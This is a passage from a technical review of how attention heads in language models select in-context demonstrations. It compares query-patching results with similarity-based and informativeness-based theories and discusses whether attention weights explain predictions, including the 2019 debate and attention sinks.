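A query can affect the total and the preference separately. Let $D$ be the set of demonstration tokens and $R$ all other tokens, and let $U$ and $A$ be the tokens of unambiguous and ambiguous demonstrations. If $T$ is the total attention on demonstrations, and $T_U$ and $T_A$ are the parts that go to each kind, then for one head

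$$\frac{T}{1-T} = \frac{\sum_{j\in D} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j\in R} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \frac{T_U}{T_A} = \frac{\sum_{j\in U} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j\in A} e^{s_j}}$$

If a new query lowers the logits of all demonstration tokens by 1.5 and leaves the other logits alone, the ratio of attention on demonstrations to attention on the rest of the prompt falls by a factor of about 4.5. The ratio of attention on unambiguous demonstrations to attention on ambiguous ones doesn't change. If the query instead lowers the logits of unambiguous demonstrations and raises those of ambiguous ones, the second ratio falls while the first may hardly change. Which ratio changes depends on whether the change in the query lies along a direction that separates demonstrations from the rest of the prompt or one that separates the two kinds of demonstration.

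The conference slides of Wang and colleagues give figures for one ambiguous task:

| Query taken from | Injection accuracy | Total attention on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| original prompt | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| prompt with another test input | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| prompt with other demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.82 |

Changing the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, while changing the test input lowered it by 13. But both changes lowered total attention to the demonstrations by similar amounts. If a single head had these averages, the demonstrations' logits would have fallen relative to the rest by about 1.5 when the test input changed and by about 1.2 when the demonstrations changed. In this task, then, the demonstrations also affect the final token's total attention to them.

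Wang and colleagues do not specify what kind of word replaced the test input. If the input were "swim", the replacement could be another verb, like "walk", or a different kind of word, like "Belgium". The swaps by Bakalova and colleagues suggest that another verb would have little effect on accuracy, so the losses may come mostly from words of a different kind.

### Capitalization and the clear tasks

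Capitalization was the main exception among the ambiguous tasks. In this task, changing the test input disturbed the preference for unambiguous demonstrations more than changing the demonstrations did, and it reduced injection accuracy more. Wang and colleagues infer that the test input helps resolve the task's ambiguity.

The heads may prefer the unambiguous pairs simply because their inputs resemble the test input. The ambiguous pairs have inputs that are already capitalized, such as "Jupiter", while the unambiguous pairs have lowercase inputs, such as "indigo". If the test input is also lowercase, a head that matches words by their form would attend to the informative demonstrations without measuring how informative they are. In the past-tense task, "swim" looks no more like "make" than like "let", so matching by form would not favor either. One could test this explanation by ending capitalization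 prompts with a capitalized word, such as "Venus". If similarity drives the preference, attention should move toward "Jupiter: Jupiter".

The results differ across the clear tasks. For countries and capitals, injection accuracy and attention on the demonstrations depended more reliably on the test input, but for the past-tense task they depended more on the demonstrations. A plausible reason is that a country's name already suggests a question about countries, whereas a verb such as "swim" could belong to many tasks. For sports and parks, the results varied between models and prompt lengths.

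In some clear settings, neither corruption caused a noticeable drop. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that either source can be enough to keep the query aligned. But the same result would occur if the query hardly mattered, for instance because the demonstrations' keys attracted attention from almost any query. Corrupting both sources together would distinguish these explanations, since attention should then fall under the first but not the second.

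The balance between the examples and the test input may also change with depth. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B descriptions to match with words, such as "Earth's natural satellite" with "moon". They corrupted either the examples or the test description, then restored the original output of one head at a time. The heads that significantly helped to recover the answer were in layers 17 to 40 of 80 when the examples were corrupted, and in the middle and late layers when the test description was corrupted.

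Before about layer 38, the heads that mattered for the demonstrations attended mostly to the demonstrations. Beyond about layer 40, their attention moved to the test description and the final separator. Xu and colleagues patched head outputs, so their results do not directly show what the queries contain. Still, the results make it likely that what sets the query differs between layers, and an average over function-vector heads from several layers could hide such a difference.

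### Do more changed words explain the effect?

Replacing ten demonstrations changes many more tokens than replacing one test input, so the larger effect of corrupting the demonstrations might come from the greater disruption rather than the information in them. Wang and colleagues respond that on the capitalization task, changing the one test input did more damage than changing all the demonstrations.

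This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that changing more tokens always does more harm. It doesn't show how much of the effect in the other four tasks came from disruption. In capitalization, the test input may matter so much that its effect exceeds the harm from changing many words.

The query swaps by Bakalova and colleagues are a better answer. Those queries came from prompts with the same task but entirely different words, and accuracy barely changed, so changing many words is not harmful in itself. The comparison is imperfect because they used clear tasks and measured the model's answers, while Wang and colleagues measured attention and injection accuracy. The most direct control would repeat the query patching on ambiguous prompts, using new demonstrations from the same task in the same order of ambiguous and unambiguous pairs.

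### Queries from demonstrations with another mapping

Demonstrations from an unrelated task differ from the originals in both their words and their rule. In an exploratory test on gemma-2-2b, Wang and colleagues separated the two. They kept the test input and built demonstrations that connected the words in other ways. For the past-tense task, such demonstrations could look like this:

| Mapping in the demonstrations | Example |
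|---|---|
| original | make: made |
| input to input | make: make |
| output to output | made: made |
| reversed | made: make |
| wrong output of the right kind | make: swam |
| input with another task's output | make: Beijing |
| another task's input with the output | China: made |
| another task | China: Beijing |

They recorded the final token's query in each of these prompts, inserted it into the original prompt and measured injection accuracy. For most of the five ambiguous tasks and most prompt lengths, several of the altered mappings worked about as well as the original. Queries from input-to-input, output-to-output and reversed demonstrations often gave attention and accuracy within a few points of the original's, and occasionally slightly higher. In the capitalization task, even some mappings involving another task worked well.

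The most surprising result is that taking the query from a prompt with input-to-input demonstrations often did not make the function vector worse. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, these demonstrations show copying, which is the competing task. After "make: make, let: let", the right continuation of "swim" is "swim". If heads attended more to demonstrations that match the task encoded in the query, then heads given a query from this prompt should attend more to "let: let" than to "make: made". This shift toward the ambiguous pairs should make the function vector worse.

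The function vector can still be good because the query only determines where a head reads. Even a query with no information about the past tense can produce a past-tense function vector if it makes the heads read the original value at "made".

The query still matters, because queries from unrelated tasks reduced accuracy in most ambiguous tasks. Together, the two results suggest that the query depends more on the kind of words in the demonstrations than on the rule connecting them. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that demonstrations may only need to move the query into a suitable region of its space. This fits the finding of Bakalova and colleagues that links between demonstrations mostly carry information about the kind of word. It also fits the earlier key swaps, which showed that the keys cause at least part of the preference for unambiguous pairs.

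The evidence is still thin. It comes from one small model, and injection accuracy is a best-case score, so it could miss moderate differences between queries. "About as well" also describes only many of the results, since some altered mappings did worse.

Even so, a strong match does not show that the query identifies the exact task. If the query in "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:" matches the key at "made", it may encode the past-tense rule, or only that the prompt lists verbs. One could test this by mixing past-tense and "-ing" examples in one prompt, such as "make: made" and "take: taking", and inserting queries from prompts that follow only one of the rules. If the query encodes the rule, a past-tense query should favor "make: made" and an "-ing" query should favor "take: taking". If it encodes only the kind of word, both queries should split attention between the examples in the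 same way.

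## What theory predicts about which examples get attention

Theorists study in-context learning in models simple enough to derive the best attention pattern mathematically. In the best-known account, attention goes to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the test input. In a newer one, by Wang and colleagues, it goes to demonstrations that reveal the task. In the prompt "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:", the first account predicts most attention to whichever verb is most like "swim". The second predicts most attention to "make: made", because only that pair rules out copying as the task.

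### Attention by similarity

The similarity account comes from linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden vector $w$, and each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with the number $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, sometimes with noise added. The model must predict $w \cdot x$ for a test input $x$.

To analyze this task, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used linear attention, in which each dot product directly multiplies a value. If each demonstration has the key $x_i$ and the value $y_i$, and the query is the test input, the layer predicts

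$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Suppose $w = (2, 1)$ and the prompt has two demonstrations, (1, 0) with output 2 and (1, 1) with output 3. For the test input (2, 1), the right answer is 5. The dot products with the test input are 2 and 3, so the sum is 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. With $\eta = 0.4$, the prediction is 5.2.

One step of gradient descent gives the same number. The squared error of a guess $w$ on the demonstrations, and its gradient, are

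$$E(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla E(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction $w_1 \cdot x$ is exactly the attention formula. In the example, $w_1 = (2, 1.2)$ and the prediction is again 5.2. The model's own weights do not change.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that no single layer of linear attention can do better on this task if the entries of the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such layers converged to this solution when trained, but they expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

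Even in this small example, a demonstration can be informative without being similar to the test input. If the test input is (0, 1), its dot products with the two demonstration inputs are 0 and 1, so the first demonstration gets no weight and the prediction is 1.2. But the right answer is 1, and finding it requires subtracting the first output from the second.

### What softmax models learn

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models on regression prompts with 40 demonstrations and inputs of five entries. Every head learned a rule with just two numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$. With $s_i = x_i \cdot x$, a head's contribution to the prediction is

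$$\mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\omega s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\omega s_j}}\; y_i$$

This is a form of kernel regression, which averages known outputs with weights that depend on similarity to the test input. A model with one head learned an $\omega$ of about 0.52. In a model with two heads, one had $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other had the same numbers with minus signs. The negative head attends most to the inputs least like the test input and subtracts their outputs. Because $\omega$ is small, $e^{\omega s}$ is close to $1 + \omega s$, and the two heads add up to approximately

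$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(s_i - \bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average dot product. This is nearly the gradient step again, and it predicted better than the single head.

Anyone who looked only at the negative head's attention would conclude that the model relies on the least similar examples. Attention also varies only mildly with similarity in both heads. For a typical test input, the dot products have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the positive head gives a demonstration whose dot product is one standard deviation above average about 1.3 times the weight of an average one.

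Classification gives similar results. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025), each input was a point on a sphere and took its label from the nearest of several hidden points. Trained softmax heads usually attended to the nearest demonstrations and copied their labels. In some runs, they attended to the most distant demonstrations and ruled out their labels. Linear attention did worse because many moderately close demonstrations with the wrong label could outweigh a few very close ones with the right label.

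Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this account to deeper models in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*. They trained 12-layer models on random smooth functions and found that the predictions came closer, layer by layer, to those of kernel ridge regression. That method fits the coefficients of all demonstrations jointly, so each demonstration's coefficient depends on the others. They also constructed a softmax transformer that approximates this calculation using attention that depends only on distances between inputs. A demonstration's influence can therefore depend on the other demonstrations even if attention follows similarity alone. They caution that the coefficients they recovered from the trained models are not attention weights.

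An example may need to resemble the test input in only some respects to get attention. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) constructs a softmax layer that projects the inputs onto a few directions before measuring their distance to the test input. A language model could likewise compare words by one feature, such as whether they start with a capital letter.

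### Attention by informativeness

Wang and colleagues propose a different model for tasks such as past tense. It has two tasks, A and B, which each assign +1 or −1 to every item in a finite set. A demonstration is ambiguous if both tasks give its input the same output.

The model turns each demonstration into a vector $\psi(x_i, y_i)$. One softmax head averages these vectors with weights $a_i$, and a function $\phi$ combines the average with the test input:

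$$\hat y = \phi\Bigl(x,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \psi(x_i, y_i)\Bigr)$$

The weights may depend on the test input, so the model can attend by similarity. Training minimizes the squared error plus two penalties, $\tau M^2$ and $\kappa S$. Here $M$ is the length of the longest demonstration vector, and $S$ is the steepness of $\phi$, the most its output can change per unit change in the average.

Theorem M.1 of Wang and colleagues covers prompts with 1 to $n$ demonstrations, where $n$ is at least 2 and all lengths are equally common. For any positive penalties, every global optimum that beats chance has two properties:

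- All unambiguous demonstrations of a task have the same vector, and the average works as a function vector, because $\phi$ can apply it to any test input.
- In a prompt with both kinds of demonstration, the ambiguous ones get less attention than the unambiguous ones.

The proof has four main steps.

1. **The output must not vary between prompts.** For a given task and test input, the right answer is always the same. Any variation between prompts that reveal the task only adds squared error.
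2. **The two task vectors must be opposite.** Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the averages for the two tasks. Where the tasks disagree about the test input, the outputs should be far apart, but they can differ by at most $S\,\lVert u_A - u_B\rVert$, which is at most $2SM$. A model gets the largest gap for a given penalty only if both vectors have the full length $M$ and point in opposite directions, with $\phi$ linear between them.
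3. **An ambiguous demonstration must lead to the midpoint.** If a prompt has just one demonstration, its attention weight is 1, so the average is that demonstration's own vector. An unambiguous demonstration of task A must therefore have the vector $u_A$. An ambiguous one leaves both tasks equally likely, so the best output is 0, halfway between +1 and −1. The zero vector, midway between $u_A$ and $u_B$, gives this output, but $u_A$ and $u_B$ do not.
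4. **Any weight on an ambiguous demonstration would spoil the average.** In a mixed prompt for task A, the average still has to be $u_A$. If an ambiguous demonstration with vector $m$ gets the weight $a$, then

$$(1-a)\,u_A + a\,m = u_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a\,(m - u_A) = 0$$

Since $m$ differs from $u_A$, the weight $a$ must be zero.

Suppose task A is past tense, with a vector of +1 on a line, task B is copying, with a vector of −1, and ambiguous pairs are at 0. If the head spread its attention evenly over "let: let", "make: made" and "set: set", the average would be only 1/3. The average reaches 1 only if all the attention goes to "make: made".

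### How much depends on the assumptions

In the proof, ambiguous demonstrations in mixed prompts get no attention. In ten-demonstration past-tense prompts, however, the function-vector heads of gemma-2-2b give them over a third of the attention that goes to demonstrations. The exact zero is possible only because the theorem allows infinite attention logits. With finite logits, softmax always leaves some weight. If seven of ten demonstrations are ambiguous, reducing their combined share to 1% requires the logits of the other three to be about 5.4 higher, whereas the measured preference implies a difference of only about 1.4.

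The penalty on steepness is just as important. With an average of 1/3, $\phi$ could still give the full answer by rising three times as steeply. Without the penalty, a steeper $\phi$ would be no worse, so spreading attention evenly would work as well as attending selectively. Real training has no explicit penalty of this kind, though it may favor smooth solutions for other reasons.

The second part of the theorem should also be limited to test inputs on which the two tasks disagree, because the proof requires selective attention only for those inputs. If the prompt ended in "put:", past tense and copying would both give "put", so the model could ignore the demonstrations and any attention pattern would be optimal.

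With three or more tasks, a demonstration can be partly ambiguous. One might fit tasks A and B, and another B and C. Neither identifies the task alone, but together they leave only B, so a head that ignored both would miss the information that identifies the task. Three vectors also cannot all be opposite to each other, so the proof does not directly extend to this case.

Because the model has a single layer, demonstrations cannot take in information from each other. The theorem therefore corresponds to the uncontextualized run and cannot explain why the preference grows so much in the intact model. In a language model, whether "let: let" is ambiguous depends on which tasks are consistent with the rest of the prompt, and contextualization could supply that information.

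Training may not find a global optimum, which is the best possible solution. Wang and colleagues built the model after seeing their results, so its agreement with those results is not a successful prediction. They present it as a direction for future theory and don't claim it is the ideal model of in-context learning.

The theorem does not determine how attention divides among the unambiguous demonstrations. They all have the same vector, so the head could give more weight to the most recent one, or to the one most like the test input, without changing the average. Similarity and informativeness can therefore both affect the same head.

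### Observations that would tell them apart

The two accounts make different predictions when the most similar demonstration is ambiguous. In these prompts, "create" is close in meaning to "make", and "place" is close to "set":

| Prompt | Similarity favors | Informativeness favors |
|---|---|---|
| let: let, make: made, set: set, create: | make: made | make: made |
| let: let, make: made, set: set, place: | set: set | make: made |
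| let: let, make: make, set: set, place: | set: set | make: make |

If attention moves from "make: made" to "set: set" when "place" replaces "create", the head matches inputs by meaning. If it stays on "make: made", informativeness is the better explanation, but the head might only be avoiding pairs that repeat a word. The third prompt removes that possibility because its task is copying, so every pair repeats its word, and only "make: make" rules out the past tense.

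The query-patching results already favor informativeness in most ambiguous tasks, but similarity in capitalization.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a model attends more to some examples than others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts of ambiguous demonstrations with prompts whose demonstrations identify the rule, in models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the demonstrations that identify the rule, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations. But these demonstrations contain more evidence about the rule, so they should help even a model that spreads its attention evenly.

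### Why both may hold

The two accounts fit different kinds of task. If a model has already learned the past tense, the demonstrations only have to show that the past tense is the rule to apply, and later layers can apply it to "swim", so a demonstration that resembles "swim" has no special value. In regression, or in classification with labels like "foo" and "bar", the model has no stored rule to retrieve. Each demonstration is informative mostly about inputs like its own, so it makes sense to attend to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the new one. Yu and Ananiadou's evidence for matching by similarity came from tasks of this second kind.

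The variety of tasks in training can determine which mechanism a model learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. With fewer than about 94 chains, the second attention layer spread its attention widely and averaged what it read into a task vector that identified the chain. Replacing this vector with one from another chain made the predictions follow that chain. With more chains, the layer instead found earlier occurrences of the current state and read what came next, which is a form of matching by similarity.

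The threshold depended partly on how quickly the model learned one mechanism relative to the other during training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the matching mechanism, the threshold roughly doubled, even though the model's architecture was the same.

The models trained on few chains also show that a transformer can recognize a task without selective attention. Even if a head attends to all parts of the prompt about equally, the informative parts can have more influence because of the information the head takes from them. Neither account includes this third possibility. This mechanism may work better for Markov chains than for ambiguous demonstrations, because most transitions between states carry at least some evidence about the chain.

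Both mechanisms can exist in one model. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on a few common tasks and many rare ones. For familiar tasks, the internal state was close to an average of task vectors, weighted roughly by the probability of each task given the prompt. For new tasks, the models used statistics of the prompt, which they stored in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. In a model trained on Markov chains, removing the task-vector directions eliminated the benefit of context on the common tasks but only 13% of it on new ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 2% of the benefit on the common tasks and nearly 100% on new ones.

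Large language models show signs of both mechanisms. Yan, Yang and Zhong examined 12 pretrained models on word tasks such as translating English to French. In all but one, the internal state moved toward the right task vector as demonstrations accumulated, but stayed nearly perpendicular to the task vectors when the task included an unnatural change to the words. As evidence for the similarity mechanism, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes work by Han and colleagues that used attention weights to reconstruct a language model's predictions as kernel regression, with high accuracy. The 12-model comparison is observational and concerns internal states, so it does not show which demonstrations the heads attended to.

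## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Both theories describe where a head attends, so even an experiment that confirmed one of them exactly would not show whether the attended demonstrations changed the model's answer.

### Three claims about one weight

Suppose that one head's attention pattern for "let: let, make: made, set: set, swim:" shows a weight of 0.6 from the final colon to "made". A reader could take this to mean any of three things:

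- The head read from "made".
- "Made" changed the head's output, so without it the head would have passed on a different vector.
- "Made" changed the prediction, so without it the probability of "swam" would have been different.

The attention weight shows only that the head read from "made". Queries and keys determine only the weights, so their alignment is direct evidence only of where the head reads. The head's output also depends on the values, and the prediction depends on all the other heads and every later layer. The prediction can depend on "made" even when this head gives it little or no weight, since other heads may read the word or tokens that already contain information about it.

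A short calculation shows how far weight and effect can differ inside a single head. Let $f_j$ be the value of token $j$ after the head's output matrix, so that the head's output is $o = \sum_j \alpha_j f_j$. If we mask token $j$ and let softmax share its weight among the other tokens, the output changes by

$$o_{-j} - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - f_j)$$

Removing a heavily attended token doesn't change the head's output if the vector the token supplies, $f_j$, equals that output, as it does when all the tokens supply the same vector. Removing a token with $f_j = 0$ changes any nonzero output, because the other tokens then receive more attention.

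### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued over these claims in 2019, using much smaller networks. Most of these networks had a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier turned the average into a decision. Papers often displayed the weights as a heat map and presented the darkest words as the reason for the decision.

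Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two properties that such explanations should have. One is agreement with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are some of the average correlations with attention:

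| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, no context | Leaving words out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (negative) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Newsgroups (baseball) | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Anemia (acute) | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Questions about news | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Questions needing two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

A τ of 0.44 means that the two measures agreed on 72% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was much higher in the "no context" networks, where each word's vector depended on that word alone. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM, which combines information from different words before the attention layer.

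The other property is that different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The search often found weights that differed almost as much as is possible. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while other weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Patients whom the network classified as diabetic were an exception. Moving attention to other words changed those predictions, probably because they depended on a few telling words.

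In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the classifier's decision. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the classifier again. In networks that attended to whole sentences, removing either the most attended sentence or a random one in this way left the decision unchanged in most documents. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the most attended sentence.

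They then removed vectors one by one until the decision changed. In every network that mixed words before attention, ordering the removals by gradient changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ordering them by attention did. In networks without mixing, ordering by attention generally did about as well or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the edited weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation", not "the explanation", so finding a second set of weights does not rule out the first as an explanation.

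They ran four tests. They forced attention to be uniform, to see whether the task needed it at all. They retrained the network from eight random starting points, to see how much weights vary anyway. They also trained an "adversary", a complete network that imitated the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. Finally, they gave the weights to a simple model that saw each word without its neighbors, and measured how well it classified. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

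| Task | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

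The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on every task. The adversary's weights helped on the two medical tasks, though on diabetes they helped much less than the LSTM's, and they did worse than uniform weights on both kinds of reviews. So the LSTM's weights contained information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful to a second model without having caused the first one's prediction, so this test doesn't show whether the weights explain the LSTM's predictions.

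The results from the adversaries also support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. On movie reviews, one adversary's attention was almost as different from the original model's as the measure allows (0.691 out of 0.693), yet its predictions differed by only 0.038 on average and its F1 was still 0.888. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious. According to later work summarized in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the answer also depends heavily on the task.

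### What carries over to large models

The numbers from 2019 do not apply to language models like gemma-2-2b. In the networks studied then, information from the words could reach the classifier only through the attention layer. In gemma-2-2b, 208 heads in 26 layers can all carry information, and a token's own vector also passes from layer to layer without attention. Serrano and Smith noted that multi-headed attention and self-attention, in which tokens of a text attend to each other, might behave differently. They also warned that whether the decision changes is too coarse a measure for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. The probability of the answer is a better measure.

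The argument from alternative weights does apply to demonstrations when several of them supply nearly the same vector. By the formula above, moving attention among them then hardly changes the output. Similar vectors are likely in clear tasks, where every demonstration follows the same rule, but less likely in the past-tense prompt, where "let: let" and "make: made" support different answers.

The finding about mixing applies even more strongly to a middle-layer head, because the vectors it reads have already passed through many layers of attention.

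Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights applies to any experiment that sets weights by hand. It applies less to the key swaps and the two-by-two design of Wang and colleagues, who used queries and keys that the model computed itself, though sometimes in combinations it would not produce. A causal test has also shown that the outputs of their function-vector heads can affect the answer, but it did not show which tokens those outputs came from.

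One could easily adapt the uniform baseline by forcing the function-vector heads to spread their attention evenly over the demonstrations and measuring how much accuracy falls. If accuracy hardly fell, the heads' preference for unambiguous demonstrations would explain little about the model's answers, even if that preference looked clear.

### A large weight on a small vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_j f_j \rVert$, instead of by the attention weight $\alpha_j$ alone. In tests on 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT attended heavily to periods, commas and the special tokens that mark the start of a text and the boundaries between its parts. But the vectors $f_j$ from these tokens were so short that their contributions were generally small. For the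 boundary token, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), which tended to cancel the effect of the weights.

For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Across all tokens, the standard deviation of vector length within a head averaged 22% of the mean, so for most words the weight was a fair guide to the size of the contribution. Common words were a partial exception, since they got about as much attention as rare words but had shorter vectors.

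A larger attention weight can make a smaller contribution to the prediction. To illustrate this with invented numbers for the past-tense prompt, suppose the head's output has two entries. The first raises the score of "swam" relative to "swim", and the second doesn't affect that choice.

| Token | Weight | Vector $f_j$ | Contribution $\alpha_j f_j$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
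| "let" | 0.60 | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.18, 0.24) | 0.30 |
| "made" | 0.30 | (4, 3) | (1.20, 0.90) | 1.50 |
| "set" | 0.10 | (0, 6) | (0, 0.60) | 0.60 |

"Let" has twice the attention weight of "made" but contributes a fifth as much. "Set" has the smallest weight and contributes more than "let", but none of its contribution affects the choice between "swam" and "swim". So neither the weight nor the length of the contribution vector is enough to explain the prediction, because the vector's direction also matters.

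The head's output is (1.02, 1.74). Masking "made" lowers the first entry to −0.26, and the head then favors "swim". Masking "let" raises the first entry to 3, although "let" contributed only −0.18 to it. Almost all of the effect of "let" comes from reducing the attention on the other two words. A study should therefore specify whether it measured a word's contribution or the effect of masking the word.

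Wang and colleagues add up the attention on all tokens of a demonstration, including its separators. If separators had short vectors in gemma-2-2b, as punctuation does in BERT, these sums would overstate how much a demonstration contributes to the heads' output. But Bakalova and colleagues found that links through the separators helped the same model with ambiguous prompts, so we can't assume that separators carry little information. Computing $\alpha_j f_j$ for each token would show whether the sums overstate the contribution.

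### Attention parked on the first token

In large models, attention weight and contribution usually differ most at the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the token that marks the start of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink.

Weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a token with a short value vector is a good place for it. By the triangle inequality,

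$$\lVert o \rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_j \lVert f_j \rVert$$

If 90% of the attention goes to a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest to value vectors of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.19, and the token's own vector hardly changes. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites a measurement in GPT-2 medium in which the start token's value vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average of the others.

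One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. Among the value vectors Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, the start token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

The first token suits this role because the mask lets every later token attend to it but prevents it from receiving information from them, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. It doesn't have to be a special token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that without the start token, a sink still forms at the first position within two layers. In a few-shot prompt with no start token, the first word of the first demonstration could therefore become the sink, which would look like a preference for that demonstration.

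A sink can matter even if its vector is close to zero, just as "let" mattered in the example. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the change through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further into other tokens' vectors when they removed the start token. They argue that sinks help deep models keep tokens from blending together. Some sinks may also carry content. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images and text, cites a recent analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

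Function-vector heads put much of their attention on demonstrations, but the share varies by model. For countries and capitals in the uncontextualized run, the five demonstrations get 79% of the attention in Gemma-2-2b and only 54% in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, the remaining 46% goes to the test input, the final token and any start token. Comparing demonstrations only with each other, as Wang and colleagues do for entropy, leaves the attention sink out of the calculation, but it can also hide that a head gives the demonstrations very little attention.

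### Tokens that carry other tokens' information

Even when a token contributes a lot to a head's output, the information may come from other words in the prompt. In classification prompts, heads attend to the label "foo", but the key there represents the sentence before it. A heat map of attention weights would highlight "foo" but not the sentence.

Barbero and colleagues give a bound that shows how information can take indirect routes. Let $x_i^{(0)}$ be the vector of token $i$ before the first layer and $x_j^{(L)}$ the vector of token $j$ after the last of $L$ layers. Then

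$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

$C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over heads, plus a term when the information stays at the same token. Suppose a head at the final colon gives "made" a weight of 0.5 and "let" a weight of 0.1, and a head in a lower layer at "made" gives "let" a weight of 0.4. The path from "let" through "made" has a product of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the direct weight of 0.1.

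This is only an upper limit on influence. It also leaves out a word's effect on the attention weights themselves, the effect that matters most when context changes a key.

Bakalova and colleagues found that, in ambiguous prompts, unambiguous pairs work much better when their keys and values also reflect the ambiguous pairs around them. So if a head in the intact model attends to "make: made", it may be using the contrast with "let: let" as well as the pair itself. Saying that the model used "make: made" is then only partly right, because the keys and values at that pair also depend on the other pairs.

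### From one head's output to the answer

A head's output can change without affecting the answer because other heads make up for it. Several heads may supply the same information, so that any one of them is enough. Or a later head may behave differently when an earlier head is missing, because it reads a vector that the earlier head no longer writes to.

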